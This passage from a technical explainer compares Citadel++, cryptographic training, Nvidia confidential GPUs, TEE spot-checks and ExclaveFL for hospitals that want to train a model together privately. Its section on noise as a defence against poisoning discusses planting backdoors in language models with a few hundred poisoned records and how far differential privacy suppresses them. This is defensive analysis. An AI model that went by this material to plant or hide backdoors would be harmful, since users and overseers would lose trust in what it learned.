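The difference matters if some participants collude. If the company persuades hospitals A and B to share their data, it can work out that together they contributed 0.80 and subtract this from the total. With masks that cancel, as in the original Citadel, the remainder would be hospital C's exact value, −0.20. With Citadel++'s masks, the company gets −0.13, and hospital C is still protected by the full noise, even if every other hospital colludes.

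One of the barrier's two refinements lets the admin component adjust C during training, using a noisy count of gradient lengths, because a suitable value is hard to choose in advance. In a test on handwritten digits, a value of C high enough to leave at least 75% of gradients unclipped needed so much noise that the model failed to learn.

The other refinement adds extra noise in each iteration and removes most of it in the next. If the program subtracts 70% of the noise, it can start with 3.3 times the usual amount and end up with about the same total in the finished model. Someone who intercepts the gradients from a few iterations learns less than they would under ordinary DP-SGD, but the finished model is no better protected.

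The noise protects only what the data-handling components send. The company's updating code can also test the model on a confidential test set, which apparently has no noise added. Malicious code could copy those scans into the model's weights, so the hospitals would be safer if the company supplied its own test set.

### Running code that nobody may inspect

Since the company's code is secret, the hospitals cannot check whether it is written to steal their scans. It might send them over the network, write them to a file for later collection, or switch off the privacy barrier. Citadel++ runs the code in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits what a program can access.

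The published service code has full privileges in the virtual machine and starts the company's code as a separate process with almost no privileges. That process can make a network connection only to the service code. It has its own temporary file system and cannot share memory or exchange messages with other processes. All its results must pass through the service code, which applies the mask.

The service code also starts a fresh process for every iteration and gives it only the scans needed for that iteration. Otherwise, the company's code could collect information about patients over many iterations and release it gradually, which would invalidate the privacy calculation. Starting so many processes takes time, so the service code keeps a pool of them ready.

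The developers conclude that the data stay private even if the training code is malicious, which seems slightly too strong. The privacy calculation assumes that each gradient depends on one scan, but the sandbox gives the secret training code a whole batch, and the paper does not explain what stops the code from using one patient's scan to produce all the gradients. In a batch of 64, that scan could shift the sum of the gradients by 64 times the amount the noise was chosen to hide. Running the code separately on each scan would prevent this but make training much slower.

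The code could also send signals through its timing. If it paused for a second whenever a scan showed a tumour, an accomplice at the cloud provider could work out the diagnoses by timing it. The developers acknowledge that their defences make such leaks harder but do not rule them out.

### Integrity beyond the first measurement

Anyone who could replace the service code could remove the privacy barrier and the sandbox. Attestation alone might not reveal the change, because a confidential virtual machine's measurement typically covers only the virtual firmware, the small program that starts first and loads the operating system.

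Citadel++ therefore has each piece of software verify the next. The firmware contains the expected hashes of the operating system's kernel, start-up files and settings, and checks the files it loads against them. The hardware measures the firmware, so changing any of these hashes would change the measurement.

An operator might also log in after the machine has started, as administrators of ordinary virtual machines routinely do, and nothing they do then appears in the attestation report. Citadel++ removes the usual ways in, such as remote login, and leaves only the connections that the components need to communicate. An access policy sets these rules, and the attestation report includes the policy's hash, so a hospital can check that the operator has not loosened the rules.

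The service code comes in a container image, a package of software and everything it needs to run, which the untrusted host machine downloads and stores. The host could alter the image after a one-time check, so Citadel++ uses a Linux feature that divides the image into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes the hashes until a single value remains. The access policy records that value. Whenever the virtual machine reads a block, the kernel checks it against this tree of hashes, so it can detect even a late change to one block.

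These measures provide much of what ANSSI found missing from commercial clouds. But the developers ran their tests on ordinary processors using an AMD server they controlled. For their tests on graphics processors, they rented machines from Microsoft's Azure, where they probably had less control over the firmware. Hospitals that rent machines would have the same problem.

### Noise as a defence against poisoning

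Citadel++ does little to keep out false data. Its developers assume that each hospital supplies the data it agreed to supply. They point to an earlier tool, built by three of them, that proves properties of a dataset inside a TEE. Such a tool might confirm that a file contains 10,000 scans in the right format and that 3% have a cancer label, but not that the labels are correct. Tying the key to the session only prevents a hospital from swapping its dataset later.

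Clipping and noise limit the influence of every record, including false ones, but how much this helps depends on the number of false records. Suppose that, because training is random, honest data produce a model with some dangerous fault in one run out of 1,000. Under pure differential privacy, the strictest form, an attacker who changes k records can multiply that probability by at most e^(kε).

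| False records (k) | Largest factor at ε = 0.1 | Largest factor at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 250 | 72 billion | about 10^108 |

With one false record and ε = 1, the fault appears in at most 2.7 out of 1,000 runs, which is a useful guarantee. With 250 false records, which were enough to plant a backdoor in the language-model experiments, the bound is far above 100% at either setting, so it guarantees nothing.

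*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) proves a limit of this kind for an attacker who wants to minimise some quantity, such as the distance between the trained model and the one they want. An attacker who changes k records cannot reduce the expected value of that quantity below e^(−kε) times its original value. For 250 records and ε = 0.1, this lower bound is practically zero. Citadel++ uses a slightly weaker form of differential privacy, which allows the guarantee to fail with a small probability δ, so it protects groups of records even less.

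Choosing a smaller ε doesn't solve the problem, because the limit applies equally to honest and false records. Limiting the combined effect of 250 records to a factor of 2.7 would require an ε of 0.004. The model could then learn almost nothing about a rare cancer from a hospital's 250 scans of it.

In practice DP-SGD can do better than its bound, so an attack may fail even when the bound guarantees nothing. *Amulet* (2025), which introduces software for testing how defences interact, tested DP-SGD against a backdoor in a language model with three billion parameters. At ε = 1, DP-SGD suppressed the backdoor when there were few poisoned records, and reduced accuracy by less than eight percentage points. With 673 poisoned records, it only reduced the backdoor's success rate to between 50% and 55%. The paper also cites less encouraging studies of smaller models. In one, private training made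 models more vulnerable than no defence did. In another, the benefit came entirely from clipping, at settings too loose to guarantee anything.

A more precise calculation can also guarantee more protection from the same noise. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) calculates the effect of several changed records more precisely. On two standard sets of small images, it certifies higher accuracy under attack than earlier work. One method it compares against splits the training data into 100 or more parts, trains a model on each part and combines the models' predictions by vote. Each false record can then affect only one vote, but 250 false records could be spread over every part.

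If the five hospitals trained a separate model on each hospital's data, a dishonest hospital would control only one of the five votes, however many scans it falsified. But each model would learn from only 10,000 scans, which would lose much of the benefit of training together. For Citadel++, it seems better to treat the noise as protection for patients and check for poisoned scans separately. The masks prevent the updating component from comparing hospitals, so this check would have to run in each hospital's component, before masking.

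### Accuracy and speed

The developers tested Citadel++ with four simulated contributors on public data, none of it medical. They trained a three-layer network on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, an existing pretrained language model, to sort news stories from the AG News collection into four topics.

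After 1,000 iterations, all three models had reached or were nearing the accuracy of models trained without noise, and looser privacy settings generally gave higher accuracy. Citadel++ should match the accuracy of ordinary DP-SGD because its masks add up to the same noise. The developers tested the noise correction separately on the digits. Accuracy was about the same as with ordinary DP-SGD when the program removed 70% of the previous noise, but slightly worse when it removed 90%.

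Citadel++ fine-tunes RoBERTa because DP-SGD is known to reduce the accuracy of larger models trained from scratch. The hospitals would have the same reason to start with a pretrained image model, but they would then have to trust whoever trained it.

The sandbox added 3.6% to the training time of RoBERTa with batches of 64. The developers highlight this figure, which is near the low end of the 1.9% to 56.2% range across all the tests. With the same batch size, the overhead was 8.8% for the CIFAR-10 network and 44.3% for the digit network. Larger models spend more of their time on arithmetic, so the fixed work of passing data in and out of the sandbox takes up a smaller share of training time. The lower figures are therefore more relevant to a serious medical model, although larger batches raised the overhead for the CIFAR-10 network to 18%.

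*Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* compares the speed of Citadel++ with three other systems. On ordinary processors, Citadel++ was about as fast as federated learning with differential privacy, which does not encrypt data in use. It was also about as fast as the original Citadel, which the developers moved to the same AMD hardware. Compared with *Pencil* (2024), which relies on cryptography instead of TEEs, Citadel++ was 7 to 543 times faster on ordinary processors and up to 113 times faster on graphics processors.

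Both of the top figures come from the two small image networks. Pencil could not run RoBERTa because it lacks a type of layer that the model needs, and it ran out of memory on the CIFAR-10 network with the largest batches. On a graphics processor, Pencil was slightly faster than Citadel++ in one case, the digit network with small batches. The comparison still leaves little doubt that Citadel++ is faster for models of a useful size.

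### What cryptographic training offers, and what it costs

Pencil is slow, but unlike Citadel++ it does not require the hospitals to trust a chip. The company keeps the weights, the hospital keeps the scans, and the two compute each training step together. Homomorphic encryption handles most of the multiplication, and secure multi-party computation handles the steps in between, such as setting negative values to zero.

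Multi-party computation usually starts by splitting each number into random-looking shares. For example, a patient's age of 62 could be split into 845 for one server and 217 for another. The shares add up to 1,062, and dropping the thousands digit gives 62. Neither share alone reveals anything about the age. To add two patients' ages, each server adds its own shares without contacting the other. Multiplication and most other operations require the servers to exchange messages, and training a network involves a vast number of those operations.

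With homomorphic encryption, a single server can do all the work without such exchanges, but every operation on encrypted numbers takes far more computation. Each encrypted number also contains a small random error that grows with use, and the server has to run a compute-intensive refresh procedure, called bootstrapping, before the error spoils the result. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) measured the use of finished models and found that communication was likewise the main overhead in multi-party computation, and computation the main overhead in homomorphic encryption.

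*PriFT* (Ma, Makri and Zisaric, 2026) compared the two methods on training itself. It used a pretrained model to turn data into lists of features, then trained a small network on the protected features. Both methods came close to the accuracy of unprotected training, but multi-party computation was much faster. An earlier thesis that used the same two software libraries, *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning in the Training Phase* (Ma, 2025), gives detailed timings for training a network with no layers between input and output to sort about 21,000 pictures of clothes into 46 categories.

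| Method | Unprotected training | Features protected, labels readable | Everything protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | 29 seconds | 66 hours | Not attempted |
| Multi-party computation | 1.2 seconds | 1.2 hours | 3.4 hours |

Homomorphic encryption made training about 8,200 times slower than the same training without protection, and multi-party computation made it about 3,400 times slower. The table shows a larger gap, with homomorphic encryption 57 times slower than multi-party computation, because the two experiments used different machines and training methods. Even without protection, the homomorphic encryption experiment took 24 times as long as the other. It also encrypted only part of each training step, so a full version would have been slower still.

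Distance between servers would slow multi-party computation more. Ma's two servers were in the same Amazon data centre, where a message and its reply took less than a millisecond. Huang and colleagues treat a delay of 70 milliseconds as more realistic, because two servers in one provider's building can hardly count as independent. Fully protected training needed 1.13 million rounds of communication, so at that delay, waiting for messages could take about 22 hours, even for a model far simpler than one that reads chest scans.

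Adding participants can make training much slower. In the Pencil paper's tests on a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Semi2k, a general multi-party protocol, processed about 1,100 images an hour with two parties. With five, it processed 70 an hour and exchanged nearly 58 gigabytes of data for each image. At that rate, five hospitals would need about a month for one pass through 50,000 images. Pencil avoids this growth in time and data because the company trains with one hospital at a time. Even so, ten passes through CIFAR-10 took 229 hours on a fast local network, and the participants exchanged about 17 terabytes. Training only the last layers of a pretrained model, probably the most practical use of Pencil, cut the time to 6.2 hours.

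Homomorphic encryption is improving quickly from a low base. In *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, Mihara (2026) trained a neural network on 4,800 reduced digit images, in ten passes, in 49 minutes on one graphics processor. It reached 90.35% accuracy, against 90.41% for the same network trained without encryption. In a shorter test, moving the work to the graphics processor made the program almost 49 times faster. Huang and colleagues expect future hardware to favour homomorphic encryption, since computers tend to improve faster than communication networks. But Mihara's neural network has only about 7,000 weights, and *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) describes encrypted training of deep networks as largely unexplored.

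The two methods also require different kinds of trust. In multi-party computation, the servers must not all collude. Taubert, Skuta and Lorünser (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Comparison of Cryptographic Computation Technologies for Machine Learning* that some versions of it withstand participants who break the protocol, while homomorphic encryption on its own is secure only if the server follows its instructions. Mihara's system also has a single trusted key owner, who can decrypt everything. Five hospitals would have to agree on who that should be, and they would again depend on a custodian, which they were trying to avoid.

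With either method, the participants still need differential privacy to protect the finished model, and it reduces accuracy here too. Pencil lets each hospital add noise, and its developers consider the noise level at ε = 57 sufficient against attacks that reconstruct images, but an ε that high gives practically no formal guarantee. When they added enough noise to bring ε down to 11.4, the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network fell from about 72% to 57%. *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) achieves ε = 1 on encrypted data, but each training step takes about a minute on 50 processor threads, and the method's guarantees do not yet extend to general neural networks.

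With these overheads, TEEs are the only one of the three options that could train a large imaging model for the five hospitals in a reasonable time. But Citadel++ assumes that the TEEs are secure, and excludes side channels and physical attacks on the hardware from its scope. Someone who breaks into a hospital's data handling component can read its scans, and someone who breaks into the key service at the right moment could obtain the keys to all five datasets. In multi-party computation, by contrast, someone who breaks into one server finds only meaningless shares.

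*SENTRA* (Zarezadeh, Eisoldt and colleagues, 2026) combines the two by keeping training data and weights as secret shares and processing the shares inside TEEs, so that breaking one TEE should not reveal a patient's record. The TEEs added only 8.3% to the running time, but even without them the system was just 1.29 times as fast as CrypTen, the library used for Ma's multi-party results. Hospitals that chose it would therefore still face most of the slowdown of multi-party computation.

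## Training on Nvidia's confidential GPUs: how it works and what it costs

Training a large imaging model in a reasonable time requires graphics processors (GPUs), and for years no commercial TEE included one. Early TEEs covered only part of a CPU and had little protected memory. *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning* (Casella, 2025) cites a system that worked around the memory limit by training a network one layer at a time, which made training about three times slower.

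Confidential virtual machines removed most of that difficulty. Casella ran federated learning on four Intel servers, one to combine the updates and three to train ResNet-18, an image network with 11 million weights. On CIFAR-10 images, 100 rounds took 70 minutes without protection and 86 minutes with TDX and encrypted connections. On older servers with SGX, the same kind of protection raised the time from 121 to 233 minutes.

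The remaining problem is that the CPU itself is slow. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared differentially private training in a confidential virtual machine with 64 virtual CPUs to the same training on one ordinary GPU. The virtual machine took 8 to 9.2 times as long for language models, which would turn a week of GPU training into about two months, and about 20 times as long for a small image network. These are estimates from short measurements, and most of the gap probably comes from using a CPU rather than from the protection.

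Nvidia's H100, from its Hopper generation, was the first commercial GPU with its own TEE. At first, a confidential virtual machine could use only one H100. Later software let it use several but left the traffic between them unencrypted. The next generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200, encrypts that traffic too.

### A confidential GPU session

Nvidia has published only outlines of how its protection works. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces together the details for the H100 from patents, open-source drivers and experiments.

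Suppose the software company rents a server with an H100 to train the lung model. The server first starts a confidential virtual machine and assigns the GPU to it. Nvidia's driver, the software that controls the GPU, runs inside the virtual machine, where the cloud provider cannot alter it. The GPU's protection therefore depends on the CPU's, because anyone who breaks into the virtual machine can use the GPU as the company would.

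The GPU then starts its own firmware. A security processor on the chip checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of software before running it, so the cloud provider cannot substitute a modified version.

Next, the driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive the session keys from it. The H100 uses 44 of these, with separate keys for different tasks and usually for each direction of data transfer. The GPU also turns on a firewall that restricts access from the host machine, whose administrators can normally read the GPU's control registers and memory. When Gu and colleagues scanned about four million register addresses from the host, 7.9% returned data in ordinary mode and 0.02% in confidential mode.

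Before using the GPU, a program in the virtual machine requests an attestation report from it. The GPU signs the report with a key derived from a secret that Nvidia burned into the chip. The program traces the certificates back to Nvidia, checks with an Nvidia service whether any have been revoked, and compares the report's measurements with reference values supplied by Nvidia. If these checks pass, the virtual machine can mark the GPU as ready. The hospitals therefore rely on Nvidia to make the chip, issue the certificates and define which firmware is acceptable.

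A hospital needs reports on both the virtual machine and the GPU before it releases its key. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) describes a service that collects both reports and, like the key service in Citadel++, releases the keys only after its checks succeed. The service also checks a hash of the running training program, because cloud administrators who manage workloads through Kubernetes may be able to log in to a confidential virtual machine after it has started. These checks don't protect the data if an attacker can forge the GPU's report.

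Once the virtual machine has the key, it decrypts a batch of scans. The GPU cannot access the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts the batch again with a session key and places it in a *staging buffer*, ordinary memory that both can access. The GPU fetches the batch over PCIe, the connection between CPU and GPU, checks it for tampering and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. A counter changes with every transfer, so the GPU rejects an old batch if someone sends it again.

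The GPU's computing units can work on data in the protected region but cannot then write to memory outside it. The GPU deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before another customer gets it. But while training runs, the scans are readable in the H100's memory chips. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, count this as a weakness compared with CPU TEEs, which encrypt their memory, and report that Blackwell adds memory encryption. The H100's memory sits in the same sealed package as the processor, so an attacker would have to open the package without destroying it. Nvidia does not promise protection against that kind of attack.

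If the company trains on several GPUs, the GPUs exchange gradients over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between them. On H100s, Nvidia left this traffic unencrypted for speed, so anyone who can tap the link can read it. Hospitals that worry about the cloud provider's staff should insist on Blackwell GPUs or a single H100.

### What outsiders could examine

Gu and colleagues could read and modify Nvidia's attestation tools and the open-source part of its driver. They traced six routes that data or commands take between the virtual machine and the GPU. On some routes, Nvidia had encrypted the contents of messages but not the information around them. An attacker on the host could see which commands were in progress, and might be able to repeat, reorder or skip some of them by changing the unprotected queue positions. The attacker could also infer the size of larger transfers from how long they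 took. The researchers reported all this to Nvidia. The confirmed leaks involved information about GPU management, not the training records.

Training programs send the records, weights and instructions through CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Its central parts are closed source, so Gu and colleagues could not follow the data through it. They saw CUDA collect encryption keys and call encryption functions, but had to guess what it encrypted.

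Asad and Grunseid (2026) later partly filled this gap in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They copied 8.25 gibibytes from a GPU to the CPU and recorded decryption calls covering 8.44 gibibytes. This is good evidence that large transfers are encrypted, though it provides little information about the many small structures that accompany them.

The GPU's own firmware is also closed. There is no public description of the 1,042 register fields that still returned data in confidential mode, or of why the host needs them. Gu and colleagues tested an H100 system that could not use several GPUs confidentially, so their work does not cover Blackwell's encrypted links. For now, hospitals have to trust Nvidia's claims about much of the design.

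### Why several GPUs cost more than one

In *data-parallel training*, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and trains on different records. The GPUs must add up their gradients at every step so that their copies stay identical. They usually do this in a ring, where each GPU splits its gradients into as many pieces as there are GPUs and passes pieces to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes them on. Once each GPU holds the total for one piece, the totals travel round the ring until every GPU has all of them.

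With n GPUs, this takes 2 × (n − 1) rounds of passing. If the links are encrypted, each GPU has to encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives in every round, which makes 4 × (n − 1) cryptographic operations. Large models also send their gradients in many separate batches, called buckets. With k buckets, the total for one training step is

4 × k × (n − 1)

In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted 5 buckets for the image network ResNet-50 and 142 for the language model GPT-2 XL. On four GPUs, that means 60 operations per step for ResNet-50 and 1,704 for GPT-2 XL.

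Sending many small buckets normally makes sense because the GPUs can exchange one while they compute the next. With encryption, the fixed overhead of protecting each bucket outweighs this advantage. Lee and colleagues enlarged the buckets for GPT-2 XL from 44 to about 430 megabytes, which cut the number of transfers from 145 to 9. Each transfer took 1.6 times as much cryptographic work, so the total cryptographic work fell by 90%, but doubling the bucket size from there made things worse.

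The table shows their results for four GPUs, followed by Asad and Grunseid's measurements on eight B200s. The last column compares the time for one training step with and without protection.

| GPUs | Model | Batch size per GPU | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four, emulated encryption | ResNet-50 | 1,024 | 3.3 times as long |
| Four, emulated encryption | GPT-2 XL | 1 | 41.6 times as long |
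| Four, emulated encryption, larger buckets | GPT-2 XL | 1 | 3.0 times as long |
| Eight B200s | Language model, 41 billion weights | Not stated | 13% longer |
| Eight B200s, 8-bit arithmetic | The same model | Not stated | 24% longer |
| Eight B200s | Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion weights | Not stated | 11% longer |

Lee and colleagues found an average slowdown of 8.7 times across six models on four GPUs. That figure is a poor guide for buying hardware today. Nvidia had not released the software for confidential training on several GPUs, so the researchers wrote their own encryption code and ran it on the GPUs' general computing units. Their times were similar to those on a real H100, but they made this comparison only with a single GPU, where no gradients travel between GPUs. With a batch size of one, the GPUs also did very little computation relative to the time spent exchanging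 gradients for 1.5 billion weights.

Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured Nvidia's actual link encryption by testing the same server and GPUs with encryption on and off. Encryption reduced data transfer speed between B200 GPUs by 10% to 18%, and small messages took about four times as long to arrive. It did not affect the GPUs' arithmetic. Asad and Grunseid attribute all of the training overhead to the encrypted exchanges.

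The two studies also divided the work differently. The B200 runs split each model across the GPUs, while Lee and colleagues gave every GPU a full copy. When they split the weights instead, the slowdown on two GPUs was only 21%. So the way engineers divide a model can matter as much as the hardware. Neither study reports the slowdown for ordinary data-parallel training on B200s.

### Added hours for one training run

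Take the model with 41 billion weights. One step took 13.95 seconds without protection and 15.8 seconds with it. If a training run needs 20,000 steps, then

- without protection, 20,000 × 13.95 seconds = 279,000 seconds, or 77.5 hours
- with protection, 20,000 × 15.8 seconds = 316,000 seconds, or 87.8 hours

The protection adds a little over ten hours to a run of just over three days. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic, which developers often use to save time, would be a mistake here because the protected run would then take 100 hours, 19.4 more than the same run without protection. For the mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, protection would add 80 minutes to a 12-hour run.

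The five hospitals might well fit their lung model on one GPU, so there would be no links between GPUs to encrypt. The main slowdown would come from moving scans over PCIe. Asad and Grunseid measured between 3.5 and 10 gigabytes a second for protected transfers to a B200, depending on the test, against 51.6 without protection. If a chest scan takes up 150 megabytes, 50,000 scans come to 7.5 terabytes. Moving them to the GPU once would take between 12 and 36 minutes instead of about two and a half. The training program can avoid much of this delay by loading the next batch while the GPU works on the current one, unless the model is so small that the GPU finishes before the next batch has loaded.

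A newer standard would let the GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly, making the staging buffer unnecessary. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained initial support for it in February 2026 and that more is expected.

The overhead is much less certain for models that need several servers. Confidential mode blocks the shortcut that normally lets GPUs in different servers exchange data without involving the CPUs. The data must instead go from GPU to CPU, across the network, and from CPU to GPU again, with encryption on the way. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes a second for this route on H100s, compared with 40 normally. Asad and Grunseid's figure of 10% to 13% is for one server, and they did not test this route. They also did not time attestation or the start of the virtual machine.

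### Inference figures answer a different question

Most published measurements concern *inference*, the use of a finished model. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), for example, tests two language models on one H100 and compares itself with earlier studies of inference. Vendors like to quote such figures because some of them are very low. They also vary widely:

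| GPU | Model | Batch size or simultaneous requests | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Various | 4% to 8% |
| One H200 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 1 | 62.8% |
| One H200 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 64 | 35.0% |
| One B200, standard software | Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 64 | 38.9% |
| One B200, modified software | Qwen2.5, 72 billion weights | 1 to 32 | Under 1% |
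| Eight B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | 32 | About 3% |

The H100 row comes from Chrapek and colleagues, the H200 rows from Schambach and colleagues, and the B200 rows from Asad and Grunseid.

Asad and Grunseid trace most of the variation to software. Sending the GPU one instruction takes 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can require nearly 200 instructions, so the delays add up. Standard software also makes the GPU wait while the CPU collects each finished token. Engineers can remove nearly all of this delay by bundling the instructions and collecting tokens in the background. Schambach and colleagues may have had the same problem on the H200, since their overhead also shrank as batches grew.

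These delays hardly matter in training, where ten thousand of them would add 0.12 seconds to a 14-second step. But GPUs have to exchange far more data in training than in inference, and no change of software settings removes the overhead of encrypting it. On the same eight B200s, the overhead of protection was about 3% in inference and 10% to 13% in training. A hospital that sees "under 5%" in a brochure should ask whether the figure is for inference or training.

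### Spot-checking an ordinary GPU

Many hospitals and companies own older GPUs, such as Nvidia's A100, that have no TEE. Ge and colleagues designed a way to get some of the benefit on these GPUs by using a CPU TEE to check their computations.

A company might promise to train with differential privacy but secretly leave out the noise to get a more accurate model. A regulator would want proof that the company added the noise, without having to see the data.

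In each training step, the GPU computes the gradients for a batch, clips them and sends the average to the TEE. The TEE then decides at random whether to check the step by repeating the calculation on the CPU and comparing the results. The TEE also chooses the noise, and reveals it only after the GPU has sent its gradients, so the company cannot pick gradients that cancel out the noise. Both sides then apply the same noisy update. The checks run in the background, and the TEE issues a certificate for the finished model only if all of them succeed.

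If the TEE checks a share p of the steps, the chance of catching a company that cheats on M steps is

1 − (1 − p)^M

If the TEE checked 10% of steps, it would have a 99.5% chance of catching at least one false step when there were 50, a 65% chance when there were ten, and only a 10% chance when there was one.

CPUs and GPUs round numbers differently, so their results never match exactly, even when the company is honest. The TEE therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest company could hide small changes among them. Ge and colleagues keep a running total of the differences found in checked steps and stop the training if it grows too large.

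The test of the design used one RTX PRO 6000 GPU and an AMD confidential virtual machine. Checking 10% of steps added between 4.4% and 14.9% to the training time of language models. Checks on the image network were slower because the CPU takes so long to repeat one of its steps. Checking 2% of its steps added 13% to training time, and at that rate, if 50 steps were false, the TEE would miss all of them more than a third of the time.

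Ge and colleagues argue that a few false steps do not matter much. When they simulated a company that cheated on 50 steps to get a better model, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point on five of six tasks and by 2.3 points on the other. They also found no measurable extra leakage in membership inference tests. Their argument is reasonable for a company that wants accuracy, but it does not cover one that wants to expose a patient. In their worst-case formula, M false steps out of T multiply ε by roughly 2N × √(M/T), where N is the number of records. With 50,000 scans and 10,000 steps, a single false step could multiply ε by about 1,000.

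The larger limitation is that the GPU holds the whole dataset in readable form, along with the weights and the gradients, so whoever runs it can copy the scans. The design shows that the company almost certainly added the promised noise, which protects patients from people who later receive the model but not from the company. The five hospitals therefore could not use it in place of confidential GPUs if they pooled their scans on the company's machines.

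The design fits federated learning better, because each hospital's scans would stay on a GPU it already trusts. A CPU TEE beside that GPU could give the other hospitals evidence that the update came from the agreed training program. A crafted update like the dishonest bank's −7.15 would probably fail if the TEE happened to check that step. Ge and colleagues built the design for a single trainer, so the hospitals would have to adapt it. They would also have to tune the tolerated rounding differences separately for each combination of GPU and CPU.

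## ExclaveFL: proving what each contributor did to the data

Spot-checking a GPU can show that a hospital computed its update correctly, but not how it prepared its data. Suppose the third of the five hospitals promised to remove names and dates of birth from its scan files and radiologists' reports before training. The promise matters because a model can memorise its training data, and all five hospitals receive the model. The hospital could skip the step to save time, run it with the wrong settings, or switch to another dataset halfway through training. Its model updates would probably look normal in each case.

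*ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes such departures detectable. The researchers, two of whom had earlier worked on confidential federated learning, argue that attestation at start-up is not enough because it does not show which files the program read later or which steps it completed.

Ordinary attestation also depends on the TEE keeping secrets, such as the session key for an attested connection, which stays in the TEE's memory. If the hospital's administrators extracted that key through a side channel, they could send any update, and the server would attribute it to the attested program. The hospital runs the machine, so a dishonest administrator would have plenty of time to try.

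### An environment with no secrets in software

An *exclave* is an execution environment that guarantees integrity but not confidentiality. The hardware prevents the operator from changing the code or data inside, but the operator may be able to read all of it. The only secret is the key that signs attestation reports. A separate security processor holds this key and never reveals it to software.

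Reading an exclave's memory therefore does not help the hospital forge a record. The hospital might learn every weight and hash, but a false record would still need the security processor's signature. That processor signs only what the code in the exclave submits, and it adds the code's measurement to the report. If the hospital submitted false results from its own program, the report would contain the wrong measurement.

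AMD's SEV-SNP already comes close to this design because it keeps its signing key in a security processor. However, a virtual machine authenticates its requests to that processor with keys in its own memory, and anyone who read those keys could send false requests. Guo and colleagues propose replacing the keys with a page of memory that only the exclave and the security processor can access. This requires a small change to AMD's firmware, which outsiders cannot make.

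The design gives up some privacy in return. This does no harm at the hospital, which can already read its own scans. But the exclave that averages the updates runs on the model owner's machine, so the model owner may be able to read them. ExclaveFL lets each hospital add noise for differential privacy before its update leaves, and the hospitals could also use secure aggregation. Everyone receives the model, so ExclaveFL would not suit a company that wants to keep its weights secret, as in Citadel++.

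### From a signed record to an audit

After each step, the exclave signs a record containing a hash of the input, a hash of the code and a hash of the output. Here are the third hospital's records for one round, followed by the model owner's, with invented and much shortened hashes:

| Step | Input | Code | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove identifiers | Original files (4f1) | c01 | Cleaned files (9b2) |
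| Train | Cleaned files (9b2), shared model (77a) | c02 | Hospital's update (e35) |
| Add noise | Hospital's update (e35) | c03 | Noisy update (18d) |
| Average | Noisy update (18d), four other hospitals' updates | c04 | Average (b60) |
| Change the shared model | Average (b60), shared model (77a) | c05 | New shared model (3c9) |

An auditor links two records if the output hash of one matches an input hash of the other. The links form a graph that leads from the finished model back through every round to each hospital's data. The auditor could be one of the hospitals, a regulator, or a potential buyer of the model.

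To check the promise about identifiers, the auditor starts at the new shared model, 3c9, and follows the links back to the hospital's training record. That record lists 9b2 as the dataset. The auditor then looks for a cleaning record with 9b2 as its output, and checks that that record's code hash, c01, belongs to the program that all five hospitals approved.

If the hospital had trained on the original files, its training record would contain 4f1, which no cleaning record lists as its output. A cleaning program that left in the dates of birth would have a different code hash. If someone had put the names back after cleaning, the files would no longer match 9b2. Withholding a record would leave a gap in the graph, so the hospitals do not have to trust the service that stores the records.

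The auditor can do all this without seeing a scan. The hospital's dataset hash comes from a tree of block hashes, like the one Citadel++ uses for software, and the exclave checks each block as the training program reads it. The hospital also mixes a random number into the hash, so that nobody can confirm a guess about the dataset's contents by hashing the guess.

The same graph reveals misconduct by the model owner. If the owner left out one hospital's update, the averaging record would list four input updates instead of five. If the owner sent the hospitals different versions of the shared model, their training records for that round would not match.

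ExclaveFL detects these departures but cannot prevent them. A hospital can still train on uncleaned files, and if the audit happens only at the end, the other four hospitals may already have received a model that memorised patients' names. Checking the records in every round, before averaging the updates, would be safer.

Even a complete set of records leaves some room for abuse. The records show that the approved cleaning program processed the files, but not that it found every name in the radiologists' notes. A record proves only that a step ran at least once, so a hospital could run the noise step many times and submit the result it liked best, with a genuine record. To prevent this, the program would have to take its random numbers from a source the hospital could not influence.

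### Speed, and a weaker version of the guarantee

Because they could not change AMD's firmware, Guo and colleagues tested a variant on existing SEV-SNP machines. A virtual TPM, a software imitation of a security chip, signs the records. It runs at the most privileged level of the same confidential virtual machine, where the training code cannot interfere with it. But its signing key is on the main processor, which also runs programs the operator controls, so a side channel might expose the key. The tested system therefore lacks the property that distinguishes an exclave from an ordinary TEE.

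The timings should still be a fair guide to those of a full version. Creating and signing a report took 4 milliseconds with the virtual TPM, and obtaining one from AMD's security processor took less than 7 milliseconds.

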